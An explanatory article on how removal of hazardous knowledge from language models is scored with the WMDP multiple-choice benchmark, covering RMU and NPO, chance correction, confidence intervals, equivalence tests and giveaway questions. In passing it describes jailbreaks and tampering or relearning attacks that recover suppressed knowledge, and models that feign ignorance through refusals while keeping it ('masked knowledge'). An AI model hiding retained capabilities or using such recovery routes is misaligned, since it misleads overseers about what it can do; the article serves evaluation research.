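# Scoring the removal of hazardous knowledge from AI models on multiple-choice tests that reward guessing

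## How removal of hazardous knowledge is tested

Large language models learn from very large collections of text, and some of what they learn could help a person build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, a chosen part of its knowledge. Researchers usually check the result with a multiple-choice test on the hazardous subject. The most common one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), offers four options per question, so blind guessing has an expected score of 25%, called the chance level. Researchers generally consider unlearning successful if the model's score falls to this level.

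### Two ways to keep knowledge out of a model

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but this leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model, and users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* for removing the knowledge itself, so that jailbreaks can't extract it. Virologists and security professionals, who may need the knowledge for their work, could apply for access to the unaltered model, while everyone else would get the version without it.

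One method is to filter hazardous documents out of the training data before training starts, so the model never learns from them. This is the cleaner approach, but a developer who later finds a gap in the filter must train the model again, and people who receive only the finished model cannot filter its training data. Further training on other text can also reintroduce the information.

Unlearning changes a finished model (the base model) into an unlearned model. Ideally, the result would match the model that perfect filtering would have produced, a comparable model whose training never included the hazardous knowledge. Researchers could compare the unlearned model directly with such a reference model if they had one. But Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that retraining a large model to obtain one is generally infeasible, and that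 outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. Most studies therefore use a test score instead.

Two unlearning methods come up often. One is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published together with WMDP. RMU changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally between reading a text and producing an output. It trains the model so that hazardous text pushes the activations at one layer towards a large, fixed, random vector, which the later layers process poorly. A second part of the training objective keeps the activations on ordinary Wikipedia text close to their old values.

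NPO (negative preference optimization) works on a model's outputs by lowering the probability of the original answers to a set of questions. Its effect weakens for any answer whose probability has already dropped far below its level in the base model. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes NPO as a reweighted form of gradient ascent, which is ordinary training run in reverse.

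Both methods change how the model responds to certain texts. They don't find and delete individual facts, so researchers have to test afterwards whether the knowledge is gone.

### The WMDP benchmark

WMDP appeared in March 2024 and contains 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants in the three fields wrote the questions, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. The writers started with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker must get through, and identified what an attacker would need to know at each stage. Many of the cybersecurity questions, for instance, concern what a piece of code or a network packet does. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

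The name includes the word "proxy" because the questions stand in for dangerous ones, which would spread the information the test was meant to guard if they were made public. Li and colleagues instead chose questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous kind. The team removed questions that experts flagged because they looked sensitive. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

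To check whether the harmless stand-ins track the dangerous material, the team used 122 biology questions it had withheld as too sensitive to publish. It tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the public and private questions before and after unlearning with RMU. Accuracy on the two sets was similar both times. This is reasonable evidence that the public questions can represent the more sensitive ones, though it comes from one model and one method. The comparison also can't show whether the four-option format lets knowledge go unnoticed, because both sets use that format.

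Li and colleagues caution that a model that does well on WMDP may still lack the reasoning to combine the facts into a working plan. They are more confident about low scores, writing that such models "likely lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use". Nearly all later use of the benchmark depends on this inference from low scores.

### From a question to a score

To illustrate the scoring with a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model with no knowledge of musical instruments. One test question is "How many strings does a standard violin have?", with the options A (three), B (four), C (five) and D (six). The correct option, B, is called the key, and the other three are called distractors.

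1. The testing software writes a prompt in a fixed format: a line announcing multiple-choice questions about a subject, then the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". It gives no solved examples first.
2. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The letters A, B, C and D are four tokens among many thousands.
3. The software compares the probabilities of those four letters, ignores everything else, and takes the highest as the model's answer.
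4. If that letter is the key, the question counts as correct. The score is the share of correct questions.

Before unlearning, the model might give B a probability of 0.80 and the other letters 0.05 each. Afterwards, it might put almost all the probability on a meaningless token and leave 0.0003 for A, 0.0002 for B and less for C and D. The software would record A as the answer, although the model would almost certainly not have produced a letter if it had been free to write anything. A test that always records one of the listed options as the answer is called a forced choice.

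Forced choice has the advantage of getting past refusals. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined a method that trains models to reply "I don't know". The resulting model often declined to answer open questions on the forbidden subject, yet its WMDP accuracy remained high, which the paper describes as "masked knowledge". Someone who looked only at the replies would have mistaken the refusals for ignorance. The disadvantage of forced choice is that the software also extracts a letter from a model that cannot answer anything.

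### The companion test of general ability

Wrecking a model is an easy way to lower its WMDP score to 25%. Researchers therefore also report a second score, usually from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large collection of four-option questions on school, university and professional subjects. The software scores both tests the same way. Researchers hope to see the WMDP score fall and the MMLU score stay the same.

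Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B. The first three columns give percentages, and the last gives scores on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades a model's replies in a conversation.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| After RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| After LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
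| After SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| After SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |

RMU clearly performs best, and by the usual reading it removed most of the hazardous knowledge while lowering general ability by one point. But MMLU covers so many subjects that a collapse in one hardly changes the overall score. Accuracy on its virology questions, which cover textbook material the developers wanted to keep, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, practically the chance level, and accuracy on computer security fell from 65% to 45%. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) makes the related point that when the target is biological weapons, safe microbiology is probably harder to preserve than general history, and general knowledge makes up most of what MMLU tests.

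The LLMU model got the lowest possible score for conversation, yet it correctly answered 44.7% of the MMLU questions and 59.5% of the WMDP biology questions. MMLU is therefore a weak check for damage. It has the same multiple-choice format as WMDP, and a model that is useless in conversation can still pick many correct letters.

Some researchers have begun to make the companion test harder. *RA²* (2026) puts a WMDP question before a harmless MMLU question in the same prompt and scores only the answer to the MMLU question. This reveals damage that appears only when the prompt contains hazardous material.

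### How papers read the score

More than two years after WMDP appeared, the two accuracies are still the standard way to report results. Qiu and colleagues compare 18 unlearning benchmarks and list 17 papers that used WMDP. Only TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, was used more. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names WMDP as one of three commonly used benchmarks. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was still testing a new method on it in November 2026.

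Almost everyone treats a lower score on hazardous knowledge as better. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) treats lower WMDP accuracy as stronger forgetting and higher MMLU accuracy as better preserved ability. *TULIP* (2026) counts values closer to 25%, the score expected from guessing, as more effective unlearning, and Gu and colleagues also hope for an accuracy close to that figure. The two rules conflict only below 25%, where a lower score is further from chance.

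Small differences then decide which method looks stronger. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, which also tests Zephyr-7B, reports WMDP biology scores of 27% for NPO, 29% for RMU and 26% for the two new methods. One percentage point is about thirteen questions. The NPO and RMU models differ much more on MMLU, where they score 44% and 55%, compared with 58% for the base model. The two methods evidently changed the model in quite different ways, despite the similar hazard scores.

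*SAUL* (2026) tuned every method until average WMDP accuracy was close to 25%, with less than half a percentage point between methods, and then compared the methods on MMLU. Three kept about 54% and a fourth only 41%. This design is sensible if equal scores mean equal forgetting. The paper makes the more cautious claim of comparable "benchmark-level forgetting", which is all the matched scores can support.

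### Three models with the same 25%

Suppose the developer now has a thousand questions about musical instruments, with the correct answers spread evenly across the four letters. Three unlearned models each get about 250 right.

In the first case, the knowledge has been removed, as the developer wanted. The model has no basis for favouring four strings over three, five or six, so its choices are effectively random, and no rewording of the question will bring out the answer.

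The second model's knowledge is suppressed, meaning that the model still has it but it no longer determines which letter the model picks. The model might, for example, choose A whenever a question concerns an instrument, which is right a quarter of the time. If asked for a page on how to tune a violin, the same model could explain all four strings correctly. Something similar happens outside multiple-choice tests. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes using NPO to try to make a small model forget which language an invented author writes in. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then gave the same fact in a shorter sentence.

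Li and colleagues wrote that their own method, RMU, which changes only three layers of a model, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they trained an RMU model further on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. The model may have relearned the material from that text, so the recovery does not prove that the knowledge was still there after RMU. It does show that the low score did not guarantee lasting safety.

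The third model is damaged. It can no longer parse the question, so the letter with the highest probability has nothing to do with violins. In extreme cases the damage is obvious. After gradient ascent, one model in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always", and the automatic measures gave it a perfect score for forgetting. A model that badly damaged would probably score poorly on MMLU.

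Damage confined to one area of knowledge is harder to spot. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested a Llama model with eight billion parameters after RMU. Its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text, increased by a factor of about ten thousand on the hazardous text and about a hundred on harmless text from the same fields, but did not change on Wikipedia. In the violin example, such a model would also fail on guitar repair and acoustics but still do well in geography. Ataee and Triantafillou also found, across twelve methods and four models, that similar forgetting scores can go with very different changes inside the model.

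The difference matters once the model is released. A jailbreak cannot recover knowledge that is gone, but a different prompt or a little more training may be enough to recover knowledge that the model merely suppresses. A damaged model is a poor product and may still contain the hazardous knowledge. The developer cannot tell from the score which of these models they are about to release. Correcting the score for chance does not help, because rescaling accuracy so that 25% becomes zero gives all three models a score of zero.

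Real results are also rarely exactly 25%. After RMU, accuracy on the biology questions was 31.2%. The difference could come from remaining knowledge, or partly from flawed questions whose wording reveals the correct answer.

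## Correcting the score for guessing

The adjustment that turns 25% into zero comes from educational testing and is about a century old. When multiple-choice tests spread, educators objected that examinees could earn points by guessing and that scores were higher than on comparable fill-in-the-blank tests. *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) describes the remedy of subtracting a fraction of a point for every wrong answer. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, 2023) traces the version for two-option questions (right answers minus wrong ones) to McCall in 1920 and the general formula to Holzinger in 1924.

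### Deriving the formula

The formula assumes that a respondent either knows the answer to a question or picks blindly among all the options. Suppose a model knows 400 of the thousand answers about musical instruments. It guesses on the other 600 and gets about 150 right and 450 wrong, so its raw score is 550. The tester cannot see which of the 550 were lucky guesses, but with four options there are on average three wrong guesses for each right one, so 450 wrong answers suggest about 150 lucky guesses. Subtracting these from 550 gives 400.

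With C options, each wrong answer stands for 1/(C − 1) lucky guesses. If R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones, then:

corrected score = R − W/(C − 1)

Frary gives the example of a completely ignorant examinee who guesses on 40 four-option questions. On average, the examinee gets 10 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

The same reasoning works with proportions. A respondent who knows a share k of the answers has an expected accuracy of p = k + (1 − k)/C. Solving for k gives the chance-corrected score:

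k = (p − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)

With four options this is (p − 0.25)/0.75. An accuracy of 25% becomes 0, 55% becomes 0.4, and 100% stays at 1.

Frary calls the traditional name, "correction for guessing", a "severe misnomer" and prefers "formula scoring". The corrected score can be higher than what the respondent would have scored without guessing, because people who can rule out some options do better than blind guessers. It also doesn't estimate how many answers they could have written down unprompted, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one. It subtracts only the average gain from guessing, so a lucky guesser keeps the extra marks. If the know-or-guess assumption holds, k therefore estimates how much an unlearned model knows.

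### Rankings stay the same, percentages change

If a respondent answers all N questions, then W = N − R. With four options, the corrected score is (4R − N)/3, a linear rescaling of the raw score. Models keep the same ranking, and the gap between any two grows by a factor of 4/3. Frary thinks this fact has little practical importance, because some examinees almost always leave questions blank. But the usual WMDP scoring forces a choice, so there are no blanks and the relation is exact.

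Frary concludes that raw and corrected scores are equivalent for comparing examinees with one another. They differ when someone reads a score as an amount of knowledge, as developers do when they say how much an unlearning method has removed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B on the WMDP biology questions before and after RMU and NPO. For comparison, they also used DPO (direct preference optimization), a form of safety training, to make the model prefer refusals to correct answers on hazardous subjects. The accuracies below are theirs, and the other columns are calculated from the formula.

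| Model | WMDP biology accuracy | Chance-corrected score | Fall in accuracy | Fall in corrected score | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.4% | 52.5% | – | – | 58.1% |
| After RMU | 29.9% | 6.5% | 54% | 88% | 57.1% |
| After NPO | 29.5% | 6.0% | 54% | 89% | 52.1% |
| After DPO | 27.9% | 3.9% | 57% | 93% | 49.7% |

The methods rank in the same order with or without the correction. However, RMU appears to remove about half the knowledge when judged by raw accuracy, and nearly all of it after the correction. The corrected figure is the better guide because a model that had forgotten everything would be expected to score 25% by guessing, so raw accuracy could fall by at most 61%. RMU lowered it by 54%, which is 88% of the maximum possible fall.

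The formula measures how far a model's answers have moved towards chance, whatever the cause, so a score of 88% does not show that 88% of the knowledge was removed. The DPO model has the highest percentage although it was trained to refuse, and Łucki and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy for all three methods.

The percentage removed is also sensitive to small differences in the final score. Li and colleagues' own figures for RMU, 63.7% before and 31.2% after, give a removal of 84%. The two groups' final scores differ by only 1.3 points, but the model kept 16% of its original knowledge by Li and colleagues' measurement and 12% by the other group's.

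The same correction applies to MMLU. The NPO model lost 10% of its raw MMLU accuracy and 18% of its corrected score, and the DPO model lost 14% and 25%. A paper that corrects only the hazard score makes its method look better than it is, because the correction enlarges the measured drop in hazardous knowledge while the drop in MMLU remains understated.

### Reports that measure from chance

Some reports already state reductions this way. In August 2025 Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on data without the documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful. Accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it.

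The report describes this as a 33% reduction relative to the random baseline, because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. Raw accuracy fell by only 9%, which is 29 fewer correct answers per thousand questions. Chen and colleagues give both accuracies and the baseline next to the percentage, so a reader can check the calculation. They correct the multiple-choice tests of harmless abilities in the same way.

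Both accuracies have an error of ±0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the 33% has an error of five to six percentage points. Errors of this size are hard to avoid when the starting score is close to chance, because the calculation divides by a small number.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, combine forgetting and damage in a single score:

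score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (base model's WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

The base model scores 0, and a model at chance on the hazardous questions with its general ability intact scores 1. Half of the general ability measure comes from MT-Bench, the conversation test, and half from two multiple-choice tests. This weighting greatly affected the score of a method called Gradient Difference. The method brought a Llama model with eight billion parameters to exactly 25% on the biology questions, which is chance and would have earned a 1 if the model had kept its general ability. But the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.8 to 1.3 out of 10, and the combined score was 0.17.

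### S-Unlearning and scores below chance

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, introduced another combined score, S-Unlearning. They correct the MMLU accuracy for chance and set any negative result to zero. They correct the WMDP accuracy similarly, but so that less remaining knowledge gives a higher value. They then multiply the two values to get a score between 0 and 1. A model whose MMLU accuracy is at or below chance therefore scores zero, even if it has forgotten everything hazardous.

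The formula gives about 0.21 for the base model in Łucki and colleagues' biology results, 0.40 after RMU, 0.34 after NPO and 0.32 after DPO. This ranking seems sensible, since RMU did the least damage. But the values are hard to interpret on their own. Perfect forgetting with no damage would give this model only 0.44, because its starting MMLU score was modest. The four base models that Atil and colleagues tested scored between 0.27 and 0.30 before any unlearning. Llama and Qwen models scored exactly the same with RMU as without unlearning.

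Setting negative values to zero also discards information. Atil and colleagues report scores of 0.00 for two unlearned models, including a Llama model treated with their new method. The zeros show that general ability collapsed, but a model that guesses blindly on MMLU gets the same zero as one that scores below chance.

The same happens on the hazard side, where 15% accuracy earns full marks just as 25% does. But a blind guesser would almost never score as low as 15% on a thousand questions, so a model that does must be systematically avoiding the correct answers. It may consistently favor wrong options, or it may keep choosing a letter that is rarely correct.

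Some models score below chance. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) reports accuracy separately for several groups of WMDP questions. One model, trained with a layered variant of RMU, scored 15%, 24% and 33% on three groups. The average is 24%, which looks like ordinary guessing. But 15% is too low for blind guessing if the group has more than about 70 questions, and 33% is too high if it has more than about 110.

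Setting negative corrected scores to zero before averaging also biases the result upward. A model that only guesses will score below 25% on some groups of questions and above it on others, and these deviations should cancel out in the average. They can't if the negative ones are replaced with zero. With groups of fifty questions, such a model would appear to know about 3% of the answers.

Other scores treat low accuracies differently. *EvoMU* (2026) measures forgetting as 1 minus accuracy. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) counts any distance from 25%, above or below, as a fault. The table shows how each rule rates forgetting at three accuracies. The figures for Che and colleagues' rule assume a base model with 70% accuracy and no loss of general ability.

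| Rule | 15% correct | 25% correct | 35% correct | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EvoMU* | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | higher |
| *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | lower |
| Atil and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | higher |
| Che and colleagues | 1.22 | 1.00 | 0.78 | higher |

Two of the rules give a model a better score for falling below chance than for matching it, one gives the same score for both, and one gives a worse score without showing whether the model was above or below chance. It would be simpler to publish the corrected score with its sign. The model at 15% would then score −13%, which would show readers that something other than forgetting had happened.

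### How precise the score is

A blind guesser will rarely score exactly 25%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing a standard error with every test score. The standard error for an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

For a score of 25% on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, the standard error is 1.2 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 22.6% to 27.4%. Correcting for guessing multiplies the interval's width by 4/3, and its upper end becomes 3.2% of the answers known, or about 40 questions. Knowing those 40 answers would add only about 30 correct responses, because guessing would get about ten of them right anyway. A score of 25% is therefore compatible with some remaining knowledge. On the 408 chemistry questions, the same score is compatible with knowing almost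 6% of the answers.

The RMU model's score of 29.9% has an interval from 27.4% to 32.4%, which is entirely above chance. Under the know-or-guess model, that interval corresponds to knowledge of between 3% and 10% of the answers. The "88% removed" could therefore be anywhere from about 81% to 94%, before counting the error in the base model's score.

The score is subject to sampling error even though the same model will give the same answers every time. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval above describes accuracy on the wider population, which is usually what a developer cares about, rather than accuracy on these 1,273 questions alone. But chance matters even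 on the fixed set if the aim is to estimate how many answers the model knows, because a model without the knowledge still has to pick a letter, and how often that letter is correct depends on chance.

The error is larger when comparing two models. If both score near 25% and their errors are independent, a difference has to exceed about 3.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The biology scores of 26%, 27% and 29% quoted earlier for different unlearning methods differ by less than that. After correction they become 1.3%, 2.7% and 5.3%, so one method seems to leave four times as much knowledge as another, even though the difference could be noise.

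Miller suggests reducing the error by comparing models question by question. This helps when the models tend to get the same questions right or wrong, which is common for models with some knowledge of the subject. Two models that guess blindly share no such pattern, so the method will probably help least with the near-chance scores that unlearning studies most need to compare.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. When several questions concern the same passage, the true error can be larger than calculated. Miller found a threefold increase on one reading test.

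### Testing for ignorance

If an unlearned model's score is "not significantly above chance", the data don't provide strong evidence that the score differs from chance. The difference may be too small to matter, or the test may have been too small to detect one that matters. A study that concludes from this result that the knowledge is gone is therefore making a mistake, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain for the life sciences in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*.

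If a developer uses only 100 questions, a score has to reach about 34% to be significantly above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that knows a tenth of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 32.5%, so more often than not the test would fail to detect its knowledge. Using fewer questions makes it easier for the developer to get the desired result, a score not significantly above chance.

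An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the model still knows too much, and asks whether the data are strong enough to reject this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out the procedure for psychologists. For an unlearned model it could work as follows:

1. Before testing, the developer decides how much remaining knowledge would be too much. Suppose the limit is 5% of the answers. By the know-or-guess model, this corresponds to an accuracy of 28.75%.
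2. The developer tests the model and calculates the standard error.
3. The developer subtracts 28.75% from the measured accuracy and divides by the standard error. If the result is below −1.645, the test rejects the assumption that the model knows 5% or more, with a 5% risk of error.

On the WMDP biology questions, a model would need to score about 26.7% or less to pass the equivalence test. A score of 25% passes comfortably, and all three models of Łucki and colleagues fail. A score of 27% is inconclusive because it fails the equivalence test but is also not significantly above chance, since its 95% interval includes 25%.

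This version checks only the upper limit, which is the one that matters if the worry is that the model still has hazardous knowledge. To show that a model behaves like a guesser, the developer would add a lower limit, such as 21.25%, and run a second test against it. Statisticians call this the "two one-sided tests" procedure. The model passes both tests if its 90% confidence interval lies between the limits, which here means a score between about 23.2% and 26.7%.

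The hardest part is choosing the limit. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering the training data lowered WMDP biology accuracy to "near-random chance", but a reader needs to know how close to chance is close enough. Tomek and colleagues say no universal rule exists and researchers should state and justify their choice. Drug regulators have a fixed convention for deciding whether a copy of a medicine is close enough to the original. Hazardous knowledge has no comparable figure, and a percentage may be the wrong kind of limit because one crucial step matters more than forty harmless facts.

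A strict limit also requires a large test. To show that a model knows less than 1% of the answers, a developer would need about 9,000 questions, more than twice as many as WMDP contains, even if the model scored exactly 25%. With only the biology questions, the strictest limit that a score of 25% can pass is about 2.7%.

An equivalence test also needs questions that the developer did not use to choose the model. Che and colleagues saved eight versions of a model during training with each method and reported the one with the best combined score, and *SAUL* tuned its methods to a score near 25%. Both are reasonable ways to compare methods, but a score selected for being near 25% will tend to be closer to chance than the same model's score on new questions.

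## Questions that can be answered without the knowledge

A blind guesser scores 25% on average on a four-option test, but a model without the tested knowledge can score higher by using clues in the options. Suppose the developer asks why violin makers use spruce for the top of the instrument and offers four options: it is cheap, it is heavy, it is light but stiff along the grain and so carries vibrations well, or it is colourful. Someone who knows nothing about violins will probably pick the third option because it is the longest and most specific, and could do so without reading the question. A giveaway question is one that a respondent can answer correctly from the options alone.

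On a test with many giveaway questions, a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge can score well above 25%. That model's score is the measured floor, the score a developer should expect after perfect unlearning. Chance correction and equivalence tests that use 25% as the floor will count skill at spotting giveaways as remaining hazardous knowledge.

### Answering without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave language models the options from multiple-choice questions but withheld the questions. On three datasets, the models beat a majority baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons. The researchers considered three explanations: the models might have memorised the questions during training; the options might give away the correct answer, either individually or when compared with one another; or the models might infer the missing question from the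 options and then answer it. They found no evidence of memorisation, and the appeal of individual options could not fully explain the results.

WMDP has the same problem. EleutherAI found, while preparing the tests for *Deep Ignorance*, that a program that always picks the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Under the know-or-guess formula, this program would count as knowing 28% of the answers.

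EleutherAI then gave three large models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the correct answer 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. Random guessing would produce about 20 such questions, and three models with these accuracies would produce about 180 if their successes were unrelated, so the models were evidently using many of the same cues. Memorisation of the benchmark is an unlikely explanation, because Llama 3.3, which scored highest, has a reported training cutoff three months before WMDP appeared.

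EleutherAI classed the 405 questions as giveaways and used the other 868 for its main multiple-choice results. It has also published the full set with a label for likely shortcuts, so other researchers can report both scores.

The smaller set still contains some questions that can be answered from the choices alone, because EleutherAI removed a question only if all three models got it right that way. The published accuracies imply that Llama 3.3, without seeing the questions, would still pick the correct answer on 291 of the 868, or 33.5%. The figures for Llama 4 Scout and OLMo 2 are 28.7% and 26.8%.

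### Models that never saw the documents

EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, a strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of hazardous biology vocabulary, which was about 8% of the main training data. For a third, the same filter was applied to the main training data and a weaker one to the final phase, where a classifier checked the flagged documents and restored some of them. The filtered models are close to the reference models that unlearning studies usually lack.

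The table shows their accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, with the chance-corrected score in brackets. The last row gives the fall in corrected score from the unfiltered to the strongly filtered model, also calculated from the accuracies.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 giveaway questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% (37%) | 73.33% (64%) | 43.20% (24%) |
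| Strong filter | 39.91% (20%) | 49.14% (32%) | 34.68% (13%) |
| Weak filter | 41.16% (22%) | 56.79% (42%) | 33.87% (12%) |
| Reduction by the strong filter | 46% | 50% | 47% |

Without the giveaway questions, the strongly filtered model appears to know 13% of the answers instead of 20%, and the unfiltered model 24% instead of 37%. Because both figures fall by about a third, the estimated share of the measured knowledge that the filter removed barely changes, even though the estimate of how much the filtered model still knows is much lower.

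The match between 46% and 47% is partly luck, since the second figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points if the two models' errors are independent. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The strongly filtered model's scores on the two groups average 39.3%, not 39.91%, which would make the overall reduction 49%. The strong filter looks better on all the questions, while the weak one looks better on the 868, where the difference is only seven questions.

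Filtering could also have lowered the scores by removing examples of multiple-choice tests from the training data. To check this, EleutherAI trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that its biology filter flagged. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them remained. The filtered model scores lower because it knows less biology, not because it is unfamiliar with the format.

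The remaining 13% is harder to explain. The filter may have missed some documents, or the model may be reasoning from ordinary biology. But when EleutherAI had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored close to chance, which suggests that much of their apparent knowledge comes from comparing the options.

A failed experiment also suggests that models can answer some questions without the hazardous knowledge. EleutherAI had another model rewrite hazardous biology texts to make them false, then trained filtered models on them. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, even though false statements should not teach the right answers. EleutherAI guesses that the texts made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them exploit cues in the tests.

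### Guessable and harmless cybersecurity questions

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found guessable questions while investigating why some unlearned knowledge seemed to return. They had unlearned cybersecurity facts from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, then run a relearning test, which measures how quickly knowledge comes back with further training. Accuracy rose on 21 of the 28 questions they examined, even though the further training used different facts from the same field.

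The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21 questions, but in only one of the other seven. The model may therefore have recovered some of its ability to guess rather than the facts. However, with so few questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in eleven.

One of the two questions with the strongest recovery asks what the "-max_len" setting does in LibFuzzer, an open-source tool for finding bugs in software. The answer marked correct is that it sets the maximum length of a test input, which the setting's name suggests. A test that shows the model only the answer options might not detect this cue, because the cue is in the question.

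The floor can also exceed 25% because some questions on a hazard test are harmless, and a developer would want the unlearned model to keep answering them correctly. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had people rate a sample of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. These include questions about which command changes a file's permissions and which program compresses files.

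Easley and Farquhar calculated the best achievable score from this sample. The model they used, Gemma 2 9B, answered 58% of the test correctly before unlearning. If it keeps that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guesses on the other 108, then:

floor = (108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 0.30

The true floor could be higher, because the harmless questions are fairly basic and the model may know more than 58% of the answers. If it knows all of them, the floor is 37%. The sample is also small, so with sampling error the first estimate could be from about 28% to 33%, and the second from 33% to 42%.

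The unlearning method LIRA ended at 37%, which its developers describe as the best achievable result if the model knows every harmless answer. But they stopped training once accuracy fell below 38%, so the stopping rule partly explains the match. The final score also can't show which questions the model can still answer. A model that has forgotten how to compress files but remembers some hazardous facts could also score 37%. Scoring the harmless questions separately would tell these cases apart.

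### Knowledge from outside the forget corpus

Unlearning methods usually need a forget corpus, which is a set of texts containing the knowledge to remove. The WMDP questions and the corpus released with them may not cover the same facts. If they don't, a method could remove all the knowledge in the corpus from a model and still leave it able to answer many of the questions.

In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) searched the corpus for the longer words from each correct answer, leaving out common ones. They found at least one of these words for 92.9% of the biology questions but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

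Many of these matches mean little. In one case, the word "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a document about the graphics memory of phones. Another question asks for the output of a short program, which the model has to work out step by step. Hu and colleagues inspected five cybersecurity matches and found only one where the corpus helped with the answer. They estimate that the corpus teaches the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

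This estimate is very rough. One genuine match in five is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 70%, so the corpus might cover almost none of the questions or as many as a third. But the estimate fits their results. Zephyr-7B starts at 44% on this test, 19 points above chance. If the corpus covers 10–15% of the questions and the model scores no higher on those than on the rest, completely removing the knowledge they test would lower its score by only two or three points. Their method, SHRED, lowered the score by about three to five.

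RMU lowers the score much further, to 28.2% in Li and colleagues' tests. Hu and colleagues attribute such large drops to a broader disruption of the model's reasoning about the subject, which also affects questions the corpus never covered. A developer who wants to remove all offensive cybersecurity knowledge may accept this disruption, but one who wants to remove the contents of particular documents should expect a score far above 25% even if the removal succeeds completely.

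### Problems with removing giveaway questions

One remedy is to delete the questions that a model can answer from the options alone, as EleutherAI did. This may also remove valid tests of knowledge, because a model may use its knowledge of the subject to pick the correct option.

EleutherAI's results suggest that models often use the hazardous knowledge even on questions that can be answered without it. If general test-taking skill were enough for these giveaway questions, the filtered model would do about as well on them as the unfiltered one. With the strong filter, the model scored 24 points lower on the 405 giveaway questions (about 98 fewer correct answers) and 9 points lower on the other 868 (about 74 fewer). Deleting the giveaway questions therefore removes less than a third of the test but more than half of the lost correct answers that show filtering worked.

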